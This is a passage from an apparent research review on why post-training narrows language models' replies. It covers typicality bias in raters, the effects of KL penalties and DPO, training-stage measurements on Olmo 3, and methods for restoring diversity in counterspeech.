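An organisation that finds one model too repetitive could rotate between several. The best test of this idea is in *We're Different, We're the Same*, where Wenger and Kenett (2025) gave standard creativity tests to 102 people and to seven models from seven developers, all from 2024 or earlier. In one test, participants listed unusual uses for objects such as a fork or a book. The models' lists were about as original as people's when scored one at a time, but the average distance between two models' lists was 0.459, compared with 0.738 between two people's.

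That is a 38% shortfall, which shrinks to 17% when only one-word answers are counted (0.708 against 0.850), so much of it may come from phrasing here too. Changing developers also made no detectable difference. The average distance between models was 0.441 for five Llama models and 0.445 for the seven unrelated models, though the test had little power to detect a small gap.

Stock names are a more hopeful case, because the most common ones differ between models. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) found "Elias" 10,752 times per million tokens in stories by Gemini Flash-Lite, but only nine times per million in stories by Claude Haiku 4.5. Combining the two models' stories would make the name less frequent than in Gemini Flash-Lite's alone. Mixing models would do less to vary the metaphor about time, because the river appeared in 90% of the pooled answers from 43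 models.

Jiang and colleagues warn that people who combine several models' output as training data may overestimate how varied it is. By the same reasoning, using several models may not restore variety in counterspeech. The stock phrases researchers have found in replies from OpenAI, Meta and Mistral models support this inference, but none of the counterspeech studies discussed here measured the variety of replies from a mix of models.

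The measurement would be simple. If a system picks one of m models at random for each reply, the average distance between two replies to the same comment is:

average distance = (1/m) × distance within a model + (1 − 1/m) × distance between models

If two replies from the same model were 0.20 apart on average and two from different models were 0.25 apart, rotating among four models would raise the average distance from 0.20 to about 0.24. To find the actual values, researchers would need several replies to each comment from each model, and several human replies to the same comments for comparison.

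## Theory: why training on human preferences would narrow a model's replies

One explanation for this repetition is typicality bias in the people who rate responses for training. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue that among equally good responses, these raters tend to prefer familiar, predictable text. Preference optimisation then rewards predictability, so variety would fall even if the reward model and the training algorithm worked perfectly. Zhang and colleagues built a prompting method, also called verbalized sampling, on this theory.

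### From raters' taste to a narrower model

Zhang and colleagues write the reward for a reply y as:

r(y) = q(y) + α log p(y)

Here q(y) is the reply's true quality and p(y) is the probability the base model assigns to it. A base model learns from a huge amount of text, so p(y) is a rough measure of how typical the reply is. The weight α is the strength of the typicality bias, which is zero if raters care only about quality.

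RLHF looks for a model with a high average reward but penalises it for moving away from the model it started from. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log[π(y) / p(y)] over the new model's replies, where π(y) is the probability the new model gives a reply. It is zero when the two models give every reply the same probability. If β is the weight of the penalty, training maximises:

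sum over replies of π(y) × [r(y) − β log(π(y) / p(y))]

At the maximum, the bracket has the same value for every reply. Otherwise, moving a little probability from a reply with a lower value to one with a higher value would increase the total. Setting the bracket equal to a constant and rearranging gives:

π(y) ∝ p(y) × exp(r(y) / β)

The last step is to substitute the reward. Since exp(α log p(y) / β) equals p(y) to the power α/β, the result is:

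π(y) ∝ p(y)^γ × exp(q(y) / β), where γ = 1 + α/β

Without typicality bias, γ is 1 and equally good replies keep the proportions they had in the base model. Any positive bias raises γ above 1, which gives a larger share to the replies that were already common. For equally good replies, the effect is the same as sampling whole replies from the base model at a temperature of 1/γ.

The derivation assumes that RLHF starts from the base model, but developers usually start from an SFT model. The SFT model's probability then replaces the first factor of p(y), while the bias still contributes the base model's probability raised to the power α/β. The final mix of replies therefore also depends on which replies SFT made likely.

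### Three equally good replies

Suppose a base model answers a hateful comment with a polite appeal 50% of the time, a counter-question 30% of the time and sarcasm 20% of the time, and all three replies are equally good. Zhang and colleagues' lower main estimate of α is 0.57. If β is 0.1, γ is 1 + 0.57/0.1 = 6.7. Raising each probability to the power γ and rescaling gives 96.6%, 3.2% and 0.2%, so the chance that two replies are of the same kind rises from 38% to 93%.

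These figures depend heavily on β, whose value is assumed here. They also depend on whether the bias applies to a reply's total log-probability or to its average per token. The formula uses the total, but Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the average. If raters respond to the average, the exponent for a reply of L tokens is only 1 + α/(βL). The table shows how much this matters, with α fixed at 0.57.

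| Assumptions | γ | Polite appeal | Counter-question | Sarcasm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1 | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| β = 1, whole-reply bias | 1.57 | 59.3% | 26.6% | 14.1% |
| β = 0.1, whole-reply bias | 6.7 | 96.6% | 3.2% | 0.2% |
| β = 0.1, per-token bias, 50 tokens | 1.11 | 51.9% | 29.4% | 18.7% |
| β = 0.001, per-token bias, 50 tokens | 12.4 | 99.8% | 0.2% | under 0.1% |

The theory therefore gives the direction of the effect but not its size. Depending on the assumptions, the same estimate of α can imply almost no narrowing or almost total collapse. β is also meaningful only relative to the scale of the reward, so a value from one training run does not carry over to another.

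*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same formula for the best model to argue that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, because every reply the starting model could give keeps some probability. The mathematics is right, but the guarantee is weak because that probability can be very small. In the main example, sarcasm still appears, but only in about one reply in 500.

### Evidence that raters favour typical text

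Zhang and colleagues looked for the bias in HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of responses that answered the same prompt and had equal correctness ratings, and tested whether the response with the higher probability under a base model also tended to get the higher helpfulness rating.

Human raters tended to prefer responses that were more probable under the base model. The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of 0.07. An α of 0.57 means that adding 1 to a response's average log-probability per token multiplies its odds of winning by about 1.8. Two responses rarely differ by that much, and a more ordinary difference of one standard deviation multiplied the odds by 1.42 to 1.47. When Zhang and colleagues used all 28,283 pairs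 and adjusted for correctness statistically, the estimates were slightly lower, at 0.46 and 0.49.

Matching responses on correctness doesn't control for clarity, completeness, relevance, tone or length, all of which could affect helpfulness. A garbled sentence is improbable under a base model and also unhelpful, so raters who merely dislike garbled text would produce a positive α. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) ran into this problem when they tried to create less predictable stories of equal quality. The methods that made one model's stories less predictable also broke too many of them for a clean comparison.

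Length is another possible confounder. The first tokens of a text are usually the hardest to predict, so short texts can look untypical per token. In Nik Khah and Bahreini's extreme case, a one-word story, "Silence", got a very high surprise score until they put the writing prompt in front of it. If HelpSteer's raters preferred longer answers, that could explain some of their apparent preference for typical text.

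Zhang and colleagues also checked four other preference datasets with five base models, using 2,500 pairs from each dataset. The preferred response was the more probable one 54% to 62% of the time, against 50% by chance. This shows that the pattern is widespread, but the test did not control for correctness, so the preferred responses may have been more probable simply because they were better. The judgements in one dataset, UltraFeedback, came from GPT-4 rather than people. None of the five datasets focuses on counterspeech, where raters might value an unexpected joke more than they would in a summary.

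If post-training taught models to prefer predictable text, models used as judges could pass a stronger bias on to the next model. Nik Khah and Bahreini tested this by having two families of 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, choose the better of two short stories at each stage of training. With length held constant, the preference for the more predictable story grew by less than one percentage point in the best estimates, but the data could not rule out growth of about five points for the pairs that differed most.

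The judges' preference was also weak to begin with. OLMo-2's base model was 5.7 percentage points more likely to choose a story for each one-unit increase in average log-probability, while an α of 0.57 implies about 14 points when the choice is otherwise even. Zephyr's base model slightly preferred less probable stories, but the effect was not significant. Model judges therefore do not always have a typicality bias, although small models judging fiction may be a poor guide to the much larger ones that developers use.

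### Why politeness and uniformity are separate effects

Courtesy and typicality enter the formula through different terms. If raters reward courtesy, polite replies have a higher q(y). Typicality bias raises γ, which favours the most probable reply whether or not it is polite.

A base model that mostly answers rudely, as one trained on social media might, shows the difference most clearly. Suppose it uses sarcasm 50% of the time, a counter-question 30% and a polite appeal 20%. The table compares a courtesy bonus of 0.1 with a typicality bias of 0.57, with β set to 0.1 in both cases.

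| Raters' taste | Polite appeal | Counter-question | Sarcasm | Chance that two replies match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 20% | 30% | 50% | 38% |
| Courtesy only | 40% | 22% | 37% | 35% |
| Typicality only | 0.2% | 3.2% | 96.6% | 93% |

The courtesy bonus doubles the share of polite appeals and slightly increases variety, while typicality bias nearly eliminates both politeness and variety. Typicality bias can therefore explain polite replies only if the most likely replies were already polite. That may often be true of an assistant, since SFT examples tend to be courteous. The bias would then make a polite model more uniformly polite.

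A strong enough courtesy bonus would also reduce variety, by removing sarcasm and insults. But it would leave the relative probabilities of equally courteous replies unchanged, so it would not make a model repeat the same courteous phrase. The stock phrases that Song and colleagues and Martone and colleagues found therefore fit typicality bias better than a simple reward for courtesy.

The formula still applies only loosely to the counterspeech results, because it describes variety among replies to one prompt, while most of those studies compared replies to different comments. Sharpening would lower their diversity scores only if the most typical replies to different comments resembled one another. That is plausible for general appeals to respect, but less so for factual corrections.

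### How a small difference in reward becomes a large one

The competing explanations mostly use the same formula, π(y) ∝ p(y) × exp(r(y) / β), but place the problem in a different part of it. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, focus on the division by β. For any two replies, the formula gives:

π(a) / π(b) = [p(a) / p(b)] × exp((r(a) − r(b)) / β)

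The ratio between two replies' probabilities thus grows exponentially with the difference in their rewards. If two replies start out equally likely and their rewards differ by 0.1, a β of 0.1 makes the higher-reward reply 2.7 times as likely as the other. A β of 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as commonly used, makes it more than 10⁴³ times as likely. Even without typicality bias, an arbitrary error in the reward model could therefore decide which of two equally good replies the assistant gives almost every time.

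If the rewards are exactly equal, however, the exponential term is 1 and the replies keep their original proportions whatever the value of β. This is compatible with Zhang and colleagues' argument that human ratings seldom produce such ties, because typicality bias adds a little reward to the more familiar reply. GX-Chen and colleagues' formula describes how training then magnifies that advantage.

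GX-Chen and colleagues use the same mathematics to design a remedy. They give good but improbable replies a bonus, calculated so that every reply above a quality threshold ends up equally likely. In the first example above, with β at 0.1, the counter-question would need a bonus of only 0.05 and sarcasm 0.09. This amounts to a negative typicality bias with α = −β, which makes γ zero. In their experiments on language models and models that design molecules, the change improved quality and variety.

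Researchers disagree about how much the KL penalty itself narrows a model's replies. RLHF uses a "reverse" KL divergence, which has a reputation for settling on one peak of a distribution and ignoring the others. GX-Chen and colleagues show that a fully flexible model need not behave this way, and that the strength of the penalty and the scale of the rewards matter more than the type of KL divergence. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes collapse to the reverse form, but in models that cannot match their target exactly. Both results can hold because GX-Chen and colleagues describe the ideal solution, which such models cannot reach.

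*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse to maximising average reward and argues that the KL penalty only holds it back. This agrees with the formula, in which the probability of the highest-reward reply approaches 1 as β approaches zero.

### Majorities and disagreement among raters

People often disagree about which reply is better, and two papers from 2024 consider what happens to the minority's preference. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) starts from the idea that a model's replies should match the split among raters. If 51% of raters prefer a polite appeal and 49% prefer sarcasm, the model should produce each in about those proportions.

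With no KL penalty, training would make the model choose the polite appeal every time. With the penalty, the result depends on β and the starting model. If the starting model gives both replies the same probability, a β of 1 reproduces the 51%, a β of 0.1 raises it to 60%, and a β of 0.01 raises it to 98%.

The starting model's bias can affect the trained model more than the majority's preference does. Suppose that 70% of raters prefer sarcasm, but the starting model produces the polite appeal 99% of the time. At a β of 1, the trained model still produces the polite appeal about 98% of the time. Xiao and colleagues call the extreme form of this "preference collapse", and show that it can occur even if the reward model represents the raters' preferences perfectly.

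In the experiments with Llama 2 7B and OPT-1.3B, the starting model often gave nearly all the probability to one of two replies, while the reward model's preference was more evenly split. This evidence probably overstates the loss of minority views, because the probability of an exact reply falls quickly with its length. A long reply therefore looks extremely unlikely compared with a short one, even if the model often expresses the same opinion in other words.

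Xiao and colleagues propose replacing the KL penalty with a reward for entropy, which in theory makes the model's replies match raters' preferences exactly. The pure form of this method made OPT-1.3B write near-gibberish, because the reward model also gave some reward to meaningless text. A version that applies the entropy reward only to plausible replies reduced the mismatch with the reward model by 29% for Llama 2 and 41% for OPT.

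Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, trace the problem to an earlier step, the use of one reward model for groups with different tastes. Suppose that 80% of raters choose a polite appeal over sarcasm 70% of the time, while the other 20% choose the polite appeal 10% of the time. A single reward model learns only the pooled rate of 58%, which doesn't show that one group strongly prefers sarcasm.

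They prove a lower bound on the resulting loss for a group, which grows as the group's taste becomes more distinctive and its share of the raters shrinks. In one test, most of the simulated raters of film reviews wanted positive sentiment and a minority wanted brevity. The trained model wrote very positive reviews and ignored brevity completely. They propose learning a separate reward for each group, then training the model to do as well as possible for the group it serves worst.

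Averaging alone does not make replies uniform. In the sarcasm example, a model that matched the pooled figure would still be sarcastic 42% of the time. If it started with both replies equally likely, a weak penalty (β = 0.1) would cut that to about 4%. Using a single reward model determines whose preferences prevail, and the weak penalty then makes the model give the reply they favour almost every time, even if the majority is modest.

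### DPO's uneven push

DPO has the same ideal solution as RLHF, so typicality bias in its preference pairs should have the same effect if training reaches that solution. In practice, training may not reach it, and *Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2025) identifies one possible reason.

DPO's loss depends on the ratio between the probabilities of the chosen and rejected replies, so a small change in probability has more effect on the less likely reply. If the chosen reply has a probability of 0.10 and the rejected one 0.02, slightly lowering the rejected reply's probability reduces the loss about five times as much as raising the chosen reply's by the same amount. *AdaDPO* (2026) calculates the same fivefold difference for this ratio. The imbalance grows as the rejected reply becomes rarer.

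Ma and colleagues argue that this makes DPO better at suppressing rejected replies than at promoting chosen ones, and that some of the probability taken from rejected replies goes to replies that no rater has seen. Sarcasm could nearly vanish from a model's counterspeech if raters often rejected it, even if they disliked it only slightly.

This explanation of uniform output is the least complete. The two pushes are unequal when calculated in probabilities, but equal and opposite in log-probabilities. Ma and colleagues were also mainly trying to explain DPO's weaker performance, not its loss of variety. Moving probability to unseen replies could even make the output more varied, though not necessarily better.

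### What would tell the explanations apart

Several of these mechanisms could operate in the same training run, but each leads to at least one prediction that the others do not.

| Explanation | Distinctive prediction |
|---|---|
| Typicality bias (Zhang and colleagues) | Removing raters' preference for familiar text restores variety, even with the same β and raters who all agree |
| Magnified reward differences (GX-Chen and colleagues) | The winning reply can be an unusual one if its reward is slightly higher, and exact ties keep their original proportions |
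| Preference collapse (Xiao and colleagues) | The model's choices depart from the raters' split even with a perfect reward model, and can go against the majority |
| One reward for everyone (Chakraborty and colleagues) | The loss is greatest where groups of raters disagree, and separate rewards reduce it |
| DPO's uneven push (Ma and colleagues) | DPO and RLHF give different results from the same preferences, with DPO suppressing rejected styles most |

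All five concern preference optimisation, so they do not cover variety that a model loses during SFT. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) proves that SFT has no built-in tendency towards uniformity. A fine-tuned model can be less or more varied than the text it learns from, and the gap must close as the model fits that text more accurately. If replies are uniform after SFT, the cause may be too few examples or uniform examples.

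The loss of variety depends on the training data as well as the algorithm. Karouzos and colleagues compared two versions of Olmo 3 trained with the same sequence of methods but different data, and found that DPO removed much more variety from one than from the other.

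## Experiments on training: at which stage variety is lost

In the Olmo 3 models, which researchers measured after every stage of training, most of the variety disappeared during supervised fine-tuning (SFT), before preference optimisation began. Raters' typicality bias affects the later stages, so it cannot be the only cause of uniform output. Training experiments on counterspeech are older and smaller, but in one of them the model gave nearly the same stock reply every time after training.

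### Three lines from one base model

Karouzos and colleagues tested the 7-billion-parameter base model of Olmo 3 and 12 versions that its developers trained from it along three lines of training.

The Think line learned to write out its reasoning before answering. Its roughly 2.3 million SFT examples came from just two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The Instruct line answers directly, and its examples came from a wider range of sources, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. Both lines then went through DPO and reinforcement learning. For the RL-Zero line, the developers skipped SFT and DPO and applied reinforcement learning to the base model, with rewards for mathematics, code, following instructions or a general mix.

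The 15 test tasks ranged from arithmetic and programming to story writing and questions about contested topics. Karouzos and colleagues measured per-input diversity as the mean cosine distance between 16 responses to each prompt, sampled at a temperature of 0.6. For the Think models, they scored only the final answers. The table shows how much of the base model's diversity each stage removed or restored, in percentage points.

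| Tasks and line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Kept at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 15 tasks, Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| All 15 tasks, Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Contested topics, Think | −75 | −3 | +1 | 22% |
| Contested topics, Instruct | −65 | −11 | −1 | 22% |
| Story writing, Think | −56 | −6 | −1 | 37% |
| Story writing, Instruct | −49 | −9 | −4 | 37% |
| News summaries, Think | −70 | −8 | +11 | 33% |
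| News summaries, Instruct | −20 | −53 | −1 | 26% |

In the Instruct line, the loss of variety at DPO depended on the kind of task. On stories, general instructions, everyday user requests and questions on contested topics, Instruct lost 47 to 65 points at SFT and only 2 to 15 at DPO. Its large average loss at DPO comes mainly from summaries and questions with a definite answer. Counterspeech has most in common with the questions on contested topics, where SFT accounts for most of the loss in both lines.

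The RL-Zero models kept 93% of the base model's diversity. This does not rule out RLHF as a cause of lost diversity, because the rewards mostly concerned other kinds of task and did little to shape how the models discussed a contested topic. The models' stories did not improve much either, with an automated judge preferring them to the base model's only about half the time. Where a reward did apply, reinforcement learning could sharply reduce diversity. In the Instruct line, it cut the diversity of answers to school arithmetic problems by 37 points.

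### The case for blaming the training data

Think and Instruct went through the same sequence of training methods but lost their variety at different stages. Karouzos and colleagues therefore point to the training data as the cause of the difference. A student model trained on the output of two teacher models that respond in similar ways has a narrower range of responses to copy than one trained on a mix of sources.

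The design cannot establish this as the cause, because the developers started Instruct from the Think model as it stood after SFT, not from the base model. Instruct's loss of 38 points therefore combines two rounds of SFT. On average, the Think round cut diversity to 38% of the base model's level, and the Instruct round raised it to 62%. DPO then lowered it to 39% and reinforcement learning to 34%.

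The rise shows that SFT can restore variety as well as remove it. Variety rose on 13 of the 15 tasks, though on contested topics it rose only from 0.100 to 0.141, compared with 0.408 for the base model. The broader data may have caused the rise, but the developers also switched from reasoning to direct answers, and retraining a collapsed model on almost anything new might restore some variety.

The effect of DPO is equally hard to interpret. DPO removed about a tenth of the variety remaining in Think and more than a third of that remaining in Instruct, but the two lines used different preference pairs and starting models. A cleaner test would train the same base model twice on the same prompts, once with responses from two teachers and once with responses from many. The existing study shows only an association, and Karouzos and colleagues mostly describe it that way.

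Broader data also gave the finished Instruct model no lasting advantage in diversity. Both lines ended with roughly a third of the base model's diversity, so Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the data affected when and how steeply diversity fell more than how much remained at the end.

A loss at SFT does not rule out typicality bias either. The models that wrote the examples had also been post-trained. If raters' preference for familiar text had already made those models' output less varied, SFT on their responses would pass this on, even with no raters involved at that stage. SFT on responses written by a large and varied group of people would avoid this, but neither line included such a test.

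Karouzos and colleagues also tested whether writing out the reasoning itself reduced diversity. They made the Think models skip it by inserting an empty reasoning section, and report that diversity did not recover on any task. Their detailed scores only partly support this. For summaries of Reddit posts, diversity doubled from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353, and for news summaries it rose from 0.091 to 0.220. The summaries also got much worse, so some of the added diversity probably came from bad summarising. On contested topics, the task most like counterspeech, diversity rose only from 0.091 to 0.102, so their conclusion holds there.

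### More words, fewer meanings

On open-ended tasks, post-training widened the models' vocabulary but narrowed the range of meanings they expressed. The vocabulary score in the table is the number of different word sequences, corrected for length, and the meaning score is the mean cosine distance.

| Task | Vocabulary, base | Vocabulary, Think | Meaning, base | Meaning, Think |
|---|---|---|---|---|
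| Story writing | 0.23 | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.20 |
| Contested topics | 0.24 | 0.74 | 0.41 | 0.09 |
| Everyday requests | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| One-sentence news summaries | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.09 |

The one-sentence summaries show that vocabulary does not always widen. The increases elsewhere may also be exaggerated, because base models often get stuck repeating a phrase when sampled at a low temperature. This repetition lowers the vocabulary score even if the 16 responses have little in common. At the base model's recommended settings, its vocabulary score for stories rose from 0.23 to 0.36, still far below Think's 0.80.

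This split suggests how two counterspeech results that seem to conflict could both be right. In the Persian collection ParsCN, GPT-4o used nearly as wide a variety of word pairs as trained human writers, while in Lin and colleagues' study GPT-4 scored 31% lower than Twitter users on variety of meaning. A model could produce both results by finding many ways to phrase a few arguments.

That is still a conjecture. The two studies used different human groups and different models, and both compared replies to different messages, whereas the Olmo figures are for repeated answers to one prompt. Calculating semantic diversity for equal numbers of human and GPT-4o replies in ParsCN would do much to settle it.

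Embeddings may miss some disagreement too. Karouzos and colleagues used a classifier to judge whether pairs of responses implied or contradicted each other. A set of responses scores near 0 if they imply one another, 1 if they are neutral and above 1 if they contradict one another on balance. On contested topics, the base model scored 1.09, Think 1.04 and Instruct 0.95. The embeddings of Think's answers became very similar, but the answers still tended to contradict one another. Karouzos and colleagues cannot tell whether this reflects a real range of positions or incoherence.

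### Wrong answers also count as variety

Training can reduce diversity harmlessly by removing wrong answers, such as when a model stops giving 16 different numbers for the same arithmetic problem. To separate such losses from real narrowing, Karouzos and colleagues recalculated diversity using only the correct responses on tasks where software can check them.

When only correct responses were compared, about 83% of the fall in diversity remained on a test of following formatting instructions, between 57% and 64% in mathematics, and less than 10% on one of the coding tests. Recalculating from the averages in the paper's tables gives somewhat higher shares for formatting and mathematics but ranks the tasks in the same order. Some of the loss is therefore quality control, and how much depends on the task.

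Counterspeech has no answer key, but the same issue arises. A base model may continue a hateful comment instead of answering it, and these continuations would make its output more diverse. A comparison with the base model would then overstate how much diversity post-training removed. Human raters could first mark which responses are acceptable counterspeech, and the researchers could then measure diversity among only those.

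### Training counterspeech for civil conversations

Hong, Luo and colleagues ran the closest experiment on counterspeech itself in *Outcome-Constrained Large Language Models for Countering Hate Speech* (March 2024), using Llama 2 7B Chat, a 2023 model. They wanted replies that would lead either to a civil conversation or to the original poster returning without further hate. Two classifiers trained on real Reddit threads predicted these outcomes from the hateful comment and the reply.

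The researchers tried prompts that asked for the outcome, fine-tuning on human replies, and reinforcement learning with the classifiers' predictions as the reward. A reply earned 2 points if predicted incivility was low, 1 if it was medium and 0 if it was high, minus a KL penalty. They measured variety as the number of different words divided by the total number of words, which is the same as distinct-1.

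| Source of replies | Distinct-1 | Words absent from the human replies | Predicted to lead to civil conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt, most civil of five | 0.06 | 7,220 | 55% |
| Civility prompt, most civil of five | 0.04 | 7,668 | 81% |
| Reinforcement learning for civility | 0.03 | 5,575 | 77% |
| Fine-tuned on real Reddit conversations that stayed civil | 0.12 | 2,858 | 18% |
| Fine-tuned on expert replies (CONAN) | 0.11 | 1,982 | 23% |
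| Fine-tuned on crowd-written replies | 0.03 | 147 | 11% |
| Fine-tuned on crowd-written replies, then reinforcement learning for civility | 0.00 | 0 | 30% |
| Human crowd workers | 0.09 | – | 27% |

Distinct-1 fell when the prompt asked for civility and was low after reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning on real Reddit conversations gave the highest score, above the crowd workers' score. Hong and colleagues attribute this high score to the diverse, informal language of real threads.

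Differences in reply length make much of this comparison unreliable. The prompted replies tended to be long, which lowers distinct-1. The model trained only by reinforcement learning used 5,575 words that never appeared in the human replies, nearly twice as many as the model trained on real conversations. It evidently did not lack vocabulary, so its low distinct-1 may largely reflect longer replies.

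The models trained on crowd-written replies provide better evidence because they probably wrote about as briefly as the crowd workers. Fine-tuning alone left distinct-1 at a third of the human figure. Adding reinforcement learning lowered it to a value that rounds to zero across some 2,800 replies, which contained no word that the crowd workers had not used. The model must have been repeating a very small stock of sentences. Even so, its predicted share of civil conversations rose from 11% to 30%, slightly above the share for the human replies.

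That collapse is greater than the theory predicts for replies with equal rewards, which must have been common with only three reward levels. The model probably settled on a few rewarded sentences early in training and stopped producing others. The classifiers were also only moderately accurate, so those sentences may have scored well without helping much in a real conversation.

Two graduate assistants rated 50 replies from each of three methods. They found 80% of the replies from the model trained on CONAN suitable for social media, compared with 74% after reinforcement learning and 50% for the civility prompt, which sometimes produced essays, letters or whole scripts. The CONAN model was rated best and was also among the most varied, though the classifier predicted that it would produce far fewer civil conversations. Optimising for predicted civility would have favoured the methods that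 the assistants rated lower.

### A stock story traced to its training data

With open training data, researchers can also look for the source of a stock pattern. Hamilton and Mimno asked four models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think, for 20,000 stories with bare requests such as "Write a story". At least one of just 11 words, including "Elias", "keeper" and "lighthouse", appeared in 88.3% of the stories. More than half the stories mentioned a lighthouse.

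Hamilton and Mimno then searched Olmo 3's training data. Only 3,053 (3.8%) of the 78,958 stories they identified in the post-training data contained any of the 11 words. The share was higher in the later stages.

| Training stage | Stories | Share with one of the 11 words |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 68,674 | 3.0% |
| DPO (preferred responses only) | 6,876 | 8.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 3,408 | 10.9% |

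"Elias" appeared 2.7 times per million words in published novels, 52.7 times in the post-training stories and 2,428 times in the generated ones. Training therefore seems to have greatly amplified a minor pattern. Hamilton and Mimno found where the words occur, and conclude that their frequency there does not explain why the models use them so often. Mozo Quesada and colleagues therefore go too far when they cite the study as tracing the pattern to its source documents. Nobody has retrained the model without those 3,053 stories to test whether it would still write about lighthouses.

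They guess that post-training steers models away from the adult content and copyrighted characters in many of the other stories, which leaves a small set of safe ones. Another possibility is that most training stories answer detailed requests, such as one for fan fiction about a particular character, and only a few answer a simple "write a story". The lighthouse stories might be common among those few.

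The rising share across the stages fits the idea that preference data favour such stories, but Hamilton and Mimno counted only the preferred response in each DPO pair. If the rejected responses contain just as many lighthouses, the pairs would not train the model to prefer them. Generating stories from the saved SFT and DPO versions of Olmo 3 would show when the habit appeared. Researchers could also search the same data for stock phrases of counterspeech, such as "it's important to recognize".

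### Models that are too varied

In their September 2026 paper, Skobelev and colleagues argue that SFT has no built-in tendency towards uniformity. In their supporting experiments, some models started out more varied than people.

They measure variety by the chance that two answers to the same question match. If that chance is C(q) for the model and C(p) for people, the ratio is:

R = C(q) / C(p)

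R is above 1 when the model is too uniform and below 1 when it is too varied. Random errors in training tend to raise R. Suppose people split evenly between two answers, and training gives a model a 60–40 split in one run and a 40–60 split in another. The average split is right, but two answers from either model match 52% of the time instead of 50%. Systematic errors can raise or lower R. For example, a model that starts out spreading its answers too evenly will produce fewer matches than people do.

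Their proof that the gap closes as the model fits human text better rests on this limit:

|C(q) − C(p)| ≤ √KL(p‖q)

KL(p‖q) measures how badly the model predicts human answers, and SFT on human answers is designed to reduce it. If KL(p‖q) falls to 0.01, the two chances of a match differ by at most 0.10.

The researchers tested this with four small assistants, two from Google's Gemma family and two from Alibaba's Qwen family, on three large opinion surveys. Three of the assistants started out too uniform, with median ratios between 1.61 and 2.92. After training on about 3,000 examples of human answers, all four were within 10% of the human level on every survey. Training on fewer examples could make answers more uniform. Qwen3.5-2B began near the human level but reached a ratio of 2.22 on one survey before it recovered.

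On programming problems, the median ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64 before fine-tuning. Both Gemma models were too uniform and both Qwen models too varied, and fine-tuning moved all four closer to 1. The Qwen models may have looked too varied partly because they made varied mistakes, since the models' programs only had to be valid Python, while the human programs were all accepted solutions.

Choosing from a list of survey answers is much simpler than writing a reply, so counterspeech would probably need more data to reach the same accuracy. Still, the result fits Flan-T5, which matched the diversity of CROWDCOUNTER's human replies after fine-tuning. It also fits Hong and colleagues' crowd-trained model, whose output was more uniform than its training examples.

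### Rewarding a model for being different

Where suitable human replies are scarce, developers could reward variety directly. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026), also from September, presents a method called MoDA. During training, the model answers each prompt six times, with a system message assigning it a different number each time, such as "You are role 1". The numbers have no meaning at first. Each answer then receives:

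reward = quality + (distance to the most similar other answer, if quality is high enough) − penalties

The quality threshold depends on the scores of five answers by the original model to the same prompt, so a poor answer gets no reward for being unusual. The penalties discourage superficial ways of looking different, such as switching language or writing at excessive length. After training, users can cycle through the roles to get varied answers, or leave out the role number to get a single normal answer.

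The main experiment used Qwen3-8B without its reasoning mode. The table compares it with DivPO, an earlier method that applies DPO to pairs in which a good, rare answer is preferred to a poor, common one.

| Measure | Original model | DivPO | MoDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic diversity, open-ended user requests | 0.132 | 0.274 | 0.482 |
| Semantic diversity, creative prompts | 0.224 | 0.380 | 0.470 |
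| Quality, creative prompts | 4.58 | 4.87 | 5.47 |
| Semantic diversity, proposals for research papers | 0.155 | 0.233 | 0.176 |
| Average accuracy on seven general tests | 62.9% | 66.2% | 73.2% |

When asked 100 times to name a shade of blue, the trained model gave 40 different shades, compared with about 18 for the original model. Just adding role numbers to the original model's prompts produced much less variety, so most of the gain came from training.

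The creative prompts offer the best evidence that diversity and quality can rise together, because both were scored on the same answers. For the open-ended requests, the paper pairs diversity with accuracy on the general tests, which the model took without role numbers, so this accuracy does not measure the quality of the varied answers. The gain in accuracy also shrank from about 10 points to 1 when the researchers trained and tested the model with reasoning switched on.

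In that reasoning mode, the method seems to have made the answers too varied. Diversity on the open-ended requests reached 0.909, about the distance that Jiang and colleagues measured between answers to unrelated requests, although the embedding models may differ. On the creative prompts, quality fell from 4.90 to 3.39, and many of those answers may have differed because they were off topic.

Nobody has yet tried the method on counterspeech, where the quality threshold would matter greatly. If it were too loose, training would reward insults for differing from polite replies. But the threshold relies on a reward model trained on preference judgements, and if that model favours familiar text, as raters do, it could reject good jokes and blunt questions, which would then get no reward for variety. Developers would need to check the model's scores against ratings by people who write counterspeech.

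## Experiments on prompts and sampling: how the request itself narrows the reply

How varied a model's answers are depends on the request as well as on the model's training. The same assistant gives more varied answers when software leaves out the chat template or when a user asks for several answers at once. Raising the temperature increases variety much less. None of the variety experiments described here used counterspeech. The one counterspeech experiment tested a safety instruction, which made replies less well argued, though readers found their style about as suitable as without it.

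### Removing the chat template

In *The Price of Format* (2025), Yun, An and colleagues gave five small assistants the same requests with and without a chat template. Without the template, the prompt contained only the request, such as an instruction to write news about a random topic.

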